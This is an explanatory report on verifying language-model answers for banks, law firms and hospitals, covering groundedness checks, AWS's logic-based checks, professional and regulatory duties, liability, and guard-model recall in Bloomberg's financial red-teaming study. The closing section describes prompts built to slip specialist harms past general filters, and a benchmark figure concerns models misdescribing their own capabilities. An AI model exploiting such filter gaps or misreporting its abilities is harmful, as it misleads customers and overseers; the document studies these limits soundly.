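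The correction feature, which is still in preview, rewrites ungrounded text to match the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, it changes a patient's name in a summary from Kevin to Jane to match the record. It should likewise change 80 mg of furosemide to 40 mg if the record has 40. This is more useful than blocking because the doctor gets a finished summary instead of an error message. Microsoft promotes the feature as a way to reduce manual review. But a doctor who sees only the corrected version won't know that the draft contained a wrong dose, and has less reason to look for others.

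Microsoft designed its groundedness check for English. The check also accepts other languages, but a hospital in Lyon could rely less on its results for French text. A June 2024 version of Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* lists limits of 55,000 characters for sources and 7,500 for the text and question.

The real limit may have been much lower for a time. On Microsoft's support forum, J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, reported that the check flagged an ungrounded text of 750 characters but not one of 751. Longer texts produced no error message until they passed the documented limit of 7,500. This is a single user's report about a preview version, and Microsoft may since have fixed the fault. Such a failure is hard to notice, though, because a check that has stopped working gives the same result as one that has found nothing wrong. A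 hospital could guard against this by regularly sending the check a long summary with a known error.

### A faithful answer from an old document

Suppose a customer asks what the bank's easy-access savings account pays now. The bank cut the rate from 4.35% to 3.85% on 1 June, but nobody removed the March rate sheet from the document store, so the search returns it. The model replies, "The account pays 4.35%." The check gives the reply 0.98 for grounding and 0.97 for relevance, and the software passes the reply on to the customer. A customer with £20,000 would expect £870 in interest over a year and get £770.

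A higher threshold can't fix this, because the answer matches its source almost perfectly. If the model had replied with the true rate of 3.85%, the check would probably have blocked it. If the search returned both rate sheets, Amazon's check would evaluate them together as one source, so either rate would have a supporting passage.

Correction can make an answer worse, as another of Microsoft's examples shows. A customer asks for the current interest rate, and the draft answer is 5%. The source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The software changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%" and drops the date. If the rate had risen to 5% since July 2024, the correction would have replaced a true answer with a false one. With the date included, the customer would at least have known how old the figure was.

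Microsoft advises financial companies to use the most recent reliable sources. A bank can do this for savings rates by deleting the old rate sheet when it publishes a new one. A law firm has to keep every version of a statute, because a dispute about a 2023 contract may depend on the law as it stood then. It also has to label each version with the dates it was in force and search by the date that matters to the case. Hospitals have a similar problem within a single patient's stay. The medicine list from admission correctly records what the patient was taking then, but the discharge summary needs the list from the day she leaves.

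### Error rates with and without sources

General tests suggest that models are unreliable sources of obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues report that even GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer, got more SimpleQA questions wrong (26%) than right (22%). Google's FACTS Leaderboard, released in December 2025, is a broader set of tests. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Hacks/Hackers' lightly edited AI-written summary of the FACTS paper, reports that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time and that search tools help.

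OpenAI has published figures that show how much they help a single model. Two charts from August 2025, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, cover the same three tests without and with web search. LongFact asks for long answers about concepts or objects, and FActScore asks for biographies. Both tests break answers into individual claims, so the rates are presumably per claim. These are the results for gpt-5-thinking:

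| Test | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

The largest gain is on biographies, which are full of the rare facts that models recall worst. Weaker models probably gain more from browsing. The highest FActScore error rate in the charts is 37.7% without browsing and 5.7% with it, although the first chart covers seven models and the second covers five.

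gpt-5-thinking also had browsing in real ChatGPT conversations, but its 4.5% rate of wrong claims there was several times its rate on these tests. A bank's document store also differs from the open web. The bank can vet its own documents, but if one is wrong, there may be no second source to contradict it.

Summarisation tests give the model a document, so they measure only whether it sticks to the text, not whether it can find the right source. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a well-known test of this kind. In 2025, GPT-5 hallucinated in 1.4% of its summaries on this test, compared with 1.49% for GPT-4o and 1.8% for the older GPT-4, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. That is a small improvement for models that differed greatly in other abilities. At GPT-5's rate, a hospital that produced 500 summaries a day would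 have about seven containing a hallucination.

OpenAI's headline figures for its 2026 models compare one model with another, which makes it hard to separate the effect of source documents from that of a better model. FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports that OpenAI said in May that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, inaccurate claims fell by 37.3%. A fall of 52.5% could mean a drop from 20% of claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a law firm.

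In October, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presented a cheaper model as "a significant step up on factuality". Blake (2026) reports in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* that the model's error rate fell from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's internal tests, with the model set to reason only briefly. Blake treats 16.7% as the lowest error rate companies should expect in practice, which may be too pessimistic. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance in cases that users had flagged, and if the figures come from there, the prompts were much harder than everyday ones.

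OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September model, lists a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably measures whether a model claims abilities it lacks, not whether it gets doses or interest rates right, because the figure appears among the alignment results and OpenAI writes elsewhere on the page that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed Astra's rate from 4.2% to 2% within hours of publication and later changed it back. OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes and to ordinary noise of a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's system card gave "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of items.

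## The case for checking answers against written rules by formal logic

A groundedness score is an estimate, so a bank can't tell from a score of 0.97 whether a particular answer is right. But a program can prove that some answers contradict a written rule. For example, if the bank's policy is to refuse loans to anyone with less than a year in their job, and an applicant has been in theirs for six months, then "Yes, you qualify" contradicts the policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this kind of check under the name Automated Reasoning checks. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised customers mathematical proof instead of "guessing or predicting accuracy".

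The usual alternative is to have a second language model judge the first one's answer, but it can make the same kinds of mistake. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by the product's developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season. She can, but a chatbot says no. The low-season fee is $37.50, which her 40% discount reduces to $22.50, and a $10 processing fee and 10% tax raise the total to $35.75. But the park also sells credits for 60 cents, each worth a dollar of admission. Using them cuts her discount to 25%, yet with 15 credits she pays $35.34 in total. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, both now old models, judged the chatbot's answer correct, while Amazon's check found that she could get in by using credits.

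The check also shows its reasoning. It names the rules behind each verdict, and an auditor with other proof software could repeat the derivation.

### Turning a lending policy into rules

Suppose the bank uploads its policy on personal loans. Amazon's software splits the document into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each one. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Each variable has a type, such as a whole number or true-or-false, and a description that tells the translating models when to use it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the biggest single factor in accurate translation. An invented policy might produce four rules:

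| | Policy | Rule in logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody with under 12 months in their job qualifies | `(=> (< monthsInJob 12) (not eligible))` |
| 2 | Nobody whose debts take over 40% of their income qualifies | `(=> (> debtShare 40) (not eligible))` |
| 3 | Loans above £15,000 need a guarantor | `(=> (and (> loan 15000) (not guarantor)) (not eligible))` |
| 4 | Everyone else qualifies | `(=> (and (>= monthsInJob 12) (<= debtShare 40) (or (<= loan 15000) guarantor)) eligible)` |

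The arrow means "if … then" and comes before the two parts it connects. Without rule 4, the policy would contain only reasons to refuse, and the check could never prove that anyone qualifies. A bank that reserves the right to turn down any applicant has no rule 4, so the check can catch wrong promises there but can't confirm that a promise is correct.

Someone who knows the policy then tests the rules. AWS provides a report linking each rule to the sentences it came from, and generates test cases, such as an applicant with 14 months in the job who wants £20,000 and has no guarantor. The tester decides whether the policy allows each one. The tester can also add sample questions and answers with the expected result, which test the translation as well as the rules. Four rules are easy to read, but An and colleagues got 1,467 when they ran the software on a 274-page document, and few compliance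 departments would read that many closely.

### Four replies to loan applicants

Suppose the bank's chatbot tells four customers, "Yes, you qualify." Several language models (three in the researchers' tests) independently translate each exchange into the policy's variables. They separate the premises, which are the facts the customer has given, from the claim, which here is that the customer is eligible. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then tests the claim. If M is the set of rules, P the premises and C the claim, the two decisive results are:

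$$M\land P\models C\;\;\text{(valid)}\qquad\qquad M\land P\models\lnot C\;\;\text{(invalid)}$$

The symbol ⊨ means that whenever everything on the left is true, the right side is true too. To prove a claim, the solver searches for values that satisfy the rules and premises but make the claim false. If none exist, the claim follows.

| What the customer wrote | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two years in the job, debts take 25% of income, wants £10,000 | Valid | Rule 4 makes her eligible |
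| The same, but six months in the job | Invalid | Rule 1 excludes him |
| The same as the first customer, but wants £20,000 | Satisfiable | True with a guarantor, false without one |
| The same as the first customer, but "two years here, permanent for the last six months" | Translation ambiguous | `monthsInJob` could be 24 or 6 |

In the last case, two models might return 24 and the third 6, and the reply would be valid on one reading and invalid on the other. The researchers' tests required all three to agree by default. The bank has to decide whether temporary work counts and state its decision in the variable's description.

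There are seven possible findings, and AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends an action for each:

| Finding | Meaning | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Deliver the answer and log the proof |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | Rewrite the answer, or block it if rewriting fails |
| Satisfiable | The claim holds only under further conditions | Add the conditions or ask the customer |
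| Impossible | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules, or the rules conflict among themselves | Ask the customer, then inspect the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | The models disagree about the meaning | Ask the customer what they meant |
| Too complex | The text or arithmetic exceeds the limits | Split up the text or send a fallback message |
| No translations | No variable matches the text | Deliver it unchecked or use another filter |

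The check never blocks anything, so the bank's own software has to carry out these actions. If a developer sends a conversation through Amazon's standard interface as plain text, without the required markers, the check doesn't run and the system reports no error. AWS's sample code for combining findings ranks "no translations" as less serious than "valid". A reply with one proven sentence and one that matches no variable therefore counts as valid overall, unless the developer also looks at the untranslated parts, as AWS advises.

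AWS describes rewriting rejected answers as the most powerful way to use the check. An and colleagues tested this on policies from six businesses by having a language model revise rejected answers using the check's feedback. The share of answers found valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds, mostly because the model added missing conditions. However, the same check gave the feedback and judged the revisions, so the figure doesn't show how many of the revised answers were right. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is slow for a chat.

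### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), a blog post from the same month, gave no data or method for the figure. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the claim and recommended the product to finance, healthcare and legal services. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the claim to "unambiguous translations", which excludes cases like the fourth customer's.

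The closest published result is the 99.4% that An and colleagues report. They call it soundness, which isn't the same as accuracy:

$$\text{soundness}=1-\frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}=1-\frac{10}{1689}\approx 99.4\%$$

This measure does not penalize rejecting good answers, so a check that rejected everything would score 100%. A check that approved 3% of answers at random would score about 99%, because only a third of the answers in the test were bad and so only about 1% of all answers would be wrongly approved. Accuracy usually means the share of answers sorted correctly, which was just 42.4% for Amazon's check.

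The researchers started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 policy documents. Many of the answers hold only under stated conditions. The researchers created most of the bad answers by removing a condition, reversing the conclusion or merging contradictory answers. They acknowledge that such errors may not resemble the ones models make, and their version of the data isn't public. They ran each of the 563 items three times, so the 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four items. Nobody had corrected the rules before the test, which counts in the product's favour.

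Their results also allow a comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge that simply reads the policy:

| Method | Sound answers approved, of 1,131 | Bad answers approved, of 558 | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5, three verdicts agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
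| Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, one verdict | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |

This is a modest result for a method marketed as offering proof. Amazon's check was wrong in 5.6% of its approvals and the best of these judges in 7.3%, but the judge approved more than three times as many sound answers. The gap in error rates was wider in an earlier version of the paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), at 7.4% against 11.8%. That version used the older Sonnet 3.7 as the judge and a slightly smaller test set. Better models should improve Amazon's translations as well as the judges, so it's hard to predict whether the gap will keep shrinking.

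An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that a wrong approval does far more harm than a deferral. Suppose the bank's chatbot drafts 1,000 answers, 100 of them bad, and the check performs as it did in the test. It would approve about 136 answers, of which about two would be wrong. The other 864 would need rewriting or a person's attention, although about 766 of them would be fine. A bank that wants a small set of answers it can send with little review might accept that, but a bank that hopes to automate most of its customer service would not.

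### Where the certainty stops

The solver's verdict is correct if the rules and their translation into formal logic are correct. The 10 wrong approvals the researchers reported must therefore have come from errors in the rules or the translation, unless someone mislabelled the answers.

Exceptions cause many of the faults in the rules. An and colleagues found this with the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy first refuses refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and much later grants one to passengers denied boarding. The software turned both statements into absolute rules, which together made it logically impossible for a passenger to be denied boarding. The engineering company's non-compete clause has the same structure, with the exception stated separately.

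With the original Ryanair rules, the check approved 2 of 18 bad answers and 11 of 44 sound ones. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved none of the bad answers and 20 of the sound ones. Eighteen bad answers are too few to rule out a true error rate above 10%, and only about a third of the tests were new to the people making the corrections. Those people also found questions that no software could settle, such as whether a passenger can still claim a refund after taking a flight that left five hours late.

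Translation can fail even when the models agree, because they may share a misreading. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026), also at Amazon, studied how to choose among competing translations of cloud security requirements. Taking the most common version was unsafe in 5 of 20 cases that experts judged. They propose sorting the versions from strict to lenient and asking at each step whether the extra cases the next version would allow still meet the requirement. This method was safe in all 20 cases but made at least three unsafe choices in a further 152. Requiring every translation to agree, as Amazon's product did by default in its own tests, is stricter than taking the most common version, so it should fail less often.

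Some facts never reach the solver. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a pupil who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the check may find the statement valid. The bank's check would likewise accept an applicant's unverified claim of two years in the job.

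### Letting software repair the rules

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced a tool for each of these weak points, including one that repairs rules. In AWS's demonstration, the check wrongly accepts a claim that a part-time employee with eight months' service qualifies for parental leave. The translation is correct, but the only relevant rule grants leave after six months and no rule excludes part-timers. To fix this, the customer supplies the source document and, optionally, an instruction such as "make part-time employees ineligible". The software then tries changes to the rules until the failing test passes, usually within a few minutes.

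The other tool repairs descriptions. It can merge `tenureMonths` with `monthsOfService`, or specify that two years means 24 months. It doesn't need a document or tests. Both tools show a person the proposed changes and how they affect the saved tests, and nothing changes until that person accepts.

This should save a lot of work, but it makes the tests weaker evidence that the rules are correct. Software that edits rules until a test passes may fix that one case and leave a similar one wrong. A bank should keep some tests out of the system and run them only after accepting a change. AWS suggests comparing the new rules with the source document again, since a drop in the accuracy score may mean that the edits have moved the rules away from the policy.

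### Which questions fit into rules

AWS recommends the check for mortgage approvals, zoning, insurance eligibility and employee benefits, where thresholds and categories decide the outcome. A law firm could similarly encode notice periods, filing deadlines and the non-compete clause's exception for dismissal without cause. But whoever sets the true-or-false variable for that exception must still judge whether a particular dismissal was without cause, which depends on the evidence and on how courts have treated similar cases.

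A hospital could encode a maximum dose, or a rule that a certain drug requires a kidney test first. These rules wouldn't catch the discharge summary that lists 80 mg of furosemide instead of 40 mg, because 80 mg is a normal dose for some patients and only the chart shows that it is wrong for this one. Amazon's logic also works with a fixed set of variables and can't express "for every medicine on the list", so it is awkward for checking drug interactions when the number of drugs varies between patients. Deciding whether a patient is well enough to go home also takes clinical judgement.

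The method works well for fees and lending limits. It may not work well for compound interest, because AWS warns that exponents can make the check time out. A calculator would handle that better. A bank could write a rule against recommending a fund before the customer has answered questions about debts and savings, but such a rule cannot establish that the fund suits the customer. *interwhen* (2026), a paper on checking models' reasoning as they work, gives "prioritize customer satisfaction" as an example of a guideline that is hard to check reliably.

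Translating even precise rules into logic requires the right vocabulary. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) found that missing vocabulary was the main obstacle when it formalised driving law. For legal prose, AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* suggests first having a language model rewrite the document as clear rules, which adds another translation for someone to check. The AWS product accepts only American English and documents of up to 50,000 characters, so a law firm would have to split a longer statute and make sure each exception still applies to the rule it modifies.

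## The case for holding a professional responsible for every answer

Courts and regulators leave it to a person to judge whether an employer had cause to dismiss someone, or whether a patient is fit to go home. They also hold that person responsible for the parts of an answer that software has already checked, so a lawyer who files a false statement can't defend herself by showing that the software scored it 0.97 for groundedness.

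One reason is that the professional has information the software lacks. A groundedness check will pass a wrong dose that is in the chart, but the doctor who prescribed the drug may remember the right one. A law firm associate may know that a dismissed employee disputes the reason for his dismissal, which his contract wouldn't show.

Professionals also have more to lose. A court can fine a lawyer and a medical board can suspend a doctor's licence, while a software company may only lose a customer. That risk should make professionals read more carefully, but it doesn't always, since courts keep punishing lawyers for filing invented citations.

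Third, professionals owe duties that vendors don't. A lawyer must keep her client's secrets and be honest with the court, and an American broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending an investment. A vendor mostly owes what its contract specifies. If a professional's duty ended when an answer passed an automated check, clients would lose a protection they never agreed to give up.

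The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has criticised such arrangements for turning people into a "moral crumple zone" that takes the blame for a system they barely control. A hospital doctor didn't choose the model or set the threshold for its groundedness check. The objection has less force against rules that hold the whole firm responsible, as most financial rules do.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

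The American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body for US lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. *ABA Formal Opinion 512* (2026), a guide from the legal software company Vaquill AI, still treated it as the official text in October 2026. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their binding conduct rules on the ABA's model rules.

The ABA's ethics committee concluded that a lawyer who relies on a model's output without appropriate independent verification could breach the duty of competence. The appropriate amount depends on the tool and the task. The committee allowed for lighter review of output from a tool built for legal work if the lawyer has good experience with it. Partners have to set policies for how their staff use these tools and supervise that use.

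Lawyers have less discretion with court filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a federal court certifies that its legal arguments are based on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims are supported by evidence or are likely to be. The lawyer must first make an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances". In December 2023, the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas added a local rule requiring lawyers to review and verify any computer-generated content.

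In practice, the associate has to open every case she cites in a filing and confirm that it exists, supports her point and is still good law. A lawyer who checks properly and still makes an honest mistake hasn't broken Rule 11.

### Software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, not doctors, so its guidance affects doctors only indirectly. Under American law, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria for this exemption. This guidance replaces a 2022 version, according to Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance* (2026).

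The fourth criterion requires that the maker intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient. Frier Levitt, a law firm, explains that the FDA recommends identifying the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and explaining in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. The FDA's guidance sets no minimum accuracy.

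This gives software makers a strong incentive to keep a doctor in charge. A product that meets all four criteria avoids regulation as a device, so the doctor's review partly replaces the FDA's. But the criterion is about what the software is intended to make possible, so a maker can meet it even if busy doctors rarely look at the basis for a recommendation.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that, in the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions might not leave enough time for independent review. The FDA still hasn't clarified which decisions are time-critical. Covington also points out that the guidance doesn't address AI specifically or cover tools for patients, so it is little help to a hospital planning a patient chatbot.

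It may not help much with the discharge summary either, because a summary that only restates the chart doesn't recommend anything. The doctor's responsibility there comes mainly from negligence law, hospital policy and state medical boards. The Federation of State Medical Boards said in 2024 that physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and should be accountable for any harm. If a doctor signs a summary that lists 80 mg of furosemide instead of 40 mg, a court would probably ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have checked the dose against the chart.

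### Brokers and banks answer as firms

In the United States, the bank's brokerage arm would normally handle the customer's question about the global equity fund under the rules of FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokerage firms. FINRA's supervision rule requires each firm to have written procedures stating who reviews what. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) reports that FINRA expects firms to adapt these procedures to the technology they use.

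Under FINRA's communications rule, a qualified supervisor generally has to approve a written message in advance if it will reach more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. For messages to fewer people, the firm can set review procedures based on risk, which may mean reading a sample afterwards. If a chatbot gives thousands of customers a prepared answer about a fund, a supervisor would therefore probably need to approve that answer first. FINRA sets no acceptable error rate for either kind of message.

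FINRA published its latest annual oversight report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, double the share a year earlier. FINRA warns about agents that complete tasks with "minimal or no human validation" and suggests keeping them out of trading and payment systems, logging their activity in detail and making clear who can shut them down.

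Many banks still associate model risk with SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter. The banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that cites SR 11-7 as the rule for its chatbot is therefore relying on a withdrawn document whose replacement doesn't cover chatbots.

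The new guidance may still cover some of the chatbot's controls. It applies to non-generative AI and defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. A groundedness classifier that outputs a score could arguably meet that definition, even though the language model it checks falls outside the guidance. The bank would then have good reason to validate the classifier before use and monitor it afterwards, even if a vendor supplied it. The agencies let each bank set its own performance thresholds and won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

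The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage generative AI under the supervisory expectations that apply to their other risks. On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for generative AI. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.

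The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure increase. It notes that a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a human "in the loop" approves an output before anyone uses it, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. The framework creates no enforceable standards and leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI and says a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content.

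### Europe's oversight duty and its new dates

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should correct it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

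These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into regulated products, which can include medical devices.

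A system that decides whether a loan applicant is creditworthy would generally be high-risk. The associate's research tool probably wouldn't be, because the Act's category for the administration of justice covers tools for courts and similar bodies, not for law firms. The classification of a hospital's summary tool would depend on whether it counts as a medical device.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes providers declare it in their instructions, but it gives no minimum. None of the American rules sets one either:

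| Rule | Who is responsible | What they have to check | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA opinion and Rule 11 | The lawyer who advises or signs | Facts, law and citations | None |
| FDA guidance | The software maker, for letting the clinician review | The basis for each recommendation | None; the maker describes its validation |
| FINRA rules | The brokerage firm and its supervisors | Customer messages, recommendations and the use of agents | None |
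| Model-risk guidance | The bank | Non-generative models, including vendors' | The bank sets its own thresholds |
| OCC framework | The bank | Generative AI, more closely where failure would do more harm | None |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider and the organisation using the system | High-risk systems | The provider declares accuracy; no minimum |

A single legal limit on error rates would be hard to choose, because one error in a hundred might be fine for meeting notes but terrible for drug doses. A firm could also treat the limit as permission to make that many mistakes. But without a limit, two hospitals could deliver summaries with very different error rates and both say that a doctor reviewed every page.

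### Whether checking uses up the time saved

A professional who checks every answer can still save time over doing the work herself, depending on how long the checks take. Suppose a legal memorandum takes an associate four hours to write. A model drafts one in 20 minutes, citing ten cases that each take 15 minutes to check. She finishes in 2 hours 50 minutes and saves 70 minutes. If each case took 25 minutes to check, she would take 30 minutes longer than if she had written it herself.

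The usual reply is that the depth of review can follow the stakes. A check is worth making if

$$p \times r \times H > c$$

where p is the chance of an error, r the chance that the reviewer catches it, H the cost of the harm it would do and c the cost of checking. Suppose 1% of discharge summaries contain a wrong dose, the doctor would catch half of them, and each does £5,000 of harm on average. Checking the doses is then worth £25 per summary, far more than the £4 of her time it might take. A check on clumsy wording that does £20 of harm, with the same error and catch rates, would be worth only 10p.

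The ABA's committee accepts a version of this argument. It gives the example of a lawyer who uses a model to summarise many long contracts. She doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The committee doesn't specify how large that set should be, though the size matters. If the associate checks the summaries of 60 of her client's 400 employment contracts and finds no errors, she still can't be 95% confident that fewer than 17 of the other 340 summaries are wrong.

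Selective review has other limits. The associate can limit her checks to the three cases her memorandum depends on, but in a court filing she has to check every citation. Omissions take the longest to check, because a doctor may have to read the whole chart to notice a missing allergy. The formula also assumes a known r, and reviewers may catch fewer errors as they come to trust the tool.

The time saved doesn't always benefit the professional. According to the ABA's committee, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for entering the information and reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the model saved. Her client therefore benefits from the faster work and still pays for the checking.

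### Who pays for a wrong answer

Vendors' standard contracts leave most of the cost of errors with the customer. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before they rely on it. AWS provides its service "as is" under its standard customer agreement, which generally limits the company's liability to what the customer paid for that service in the previous 12 months. If a hospital pays £120,000 a year and a wrong dose leads to a £2 million claim, the hospital could recover at most £120,000 from the vendor under such a cap, and possibly nothing. Large customers can try to negotiate better terms.

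Some vendors promise to cover copyright claims over what their models produce. Microsoft has made this promise conditional on customers keeping certain filters on, so a firm that turns one off could lose the cover. These promises don't cover errors such as a wrong dose or a misread clause.

An AI vendor's disclaimer to a business customer doesn't bind the person who receives the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its website. A bank would face a similar argument if its chatbot quoted an old savings rate.

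Insurance may not cover the loss. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies left significant gaps in coverage.

European law will soon shift some of the liability back to vendors. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by defective software will be able to claim from its maker without proving negligence, and the maker can't exclude that claim by contract. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data but not purely financial loss, so a bank customer misled about a savings rate would still have to claim from the bank.

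## What general filters miss and wrongly block in professional work

A bank that is responsible for its chatbot needs to know how much its filters catch. The case for adjustable filters assumes that a general filter is good enough once the customer has tuned it. The customer can move the threshold, but that may not help if the classifier never learned to recognise insider trading. The customer can also describe a new category in words, as with Amazon's denied topics, which at least tells the filter what to look for. Researchers have tested both methods on professional text, and some have trained new filters on a sector's own material instead of using general ones.

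### Harm that only a specialist would notice

*EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the banking term "haircut" to show what a general filter can miss. A lender that takes a £100 bond as security may value it at only £85, in case the price falls, and this 15% reduction is the haircut. Someone who asks how to "obscure high haircuts" in a valuation wants to hide how risky the assets are, but the request contains no violent, hateful or sexual language for a filter to detect.

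Whether an answer is acceptable can also depend on who gives it. Gehrmann and colleagues at Bloomberg point out that a fund manager can recommend investments because that is its business, but a data company whose chatbot makes the same recommendation may have accidentally become an adviser. They also imagine a tool that gives overviews of companies. Asking it whether a company has used child labour might trigger a general filter, though an analyst would consider the question ordinary research. The text alone doesn't settle these cases, so a filter with the same settings at every firm will be wrong at some of them.

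### Bloomberg's test

The Bloomberg study, published in April 2025, used material from four red-teaming events, in which people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance tried to make systems produce unacceptable output. The systems answered financial questions using news and company filings. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the 10,400 prompts and 772 of the 7,340 answers as unsafe.

The researchers ran four guard models on this material: two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, Nvidia's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. They tested each with its default instructions and again with instructions expanded to describe the financial categories. The table gives the best recall any of the four achieved on prompts. It counts any flag as a catch, even if the model gave the wrong reason, and omits attacks on the model itself.

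| Risk category | What a user might ask for | Unsafe prompts | Best recall, default | Best recall, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Whether an option's price will rise | 930 | 32% | 73% |
| Misconduct | A contact inside another firm's trading desk | 597 | 43% | 56% |
| Confidential disclosure | A company's unannounced products | 692 | 14% | 24% |
| Personal data | Where a named person lives | 701 | 41% | 41% |
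| Defamation | Which analysts sell drugs | 326 | 12% | 20% |
| Counterfactual narrative | How a named person caused the opioid crisis | 287 | 16% | 26% |
| Irrelevance | Whether to quit a job | 454 | 13% | 16% |
| Offensive language | A racist joke | 46 | 43% | 52% |
| Discrimination | Which populations are too large | 10 | 50% | 60% |
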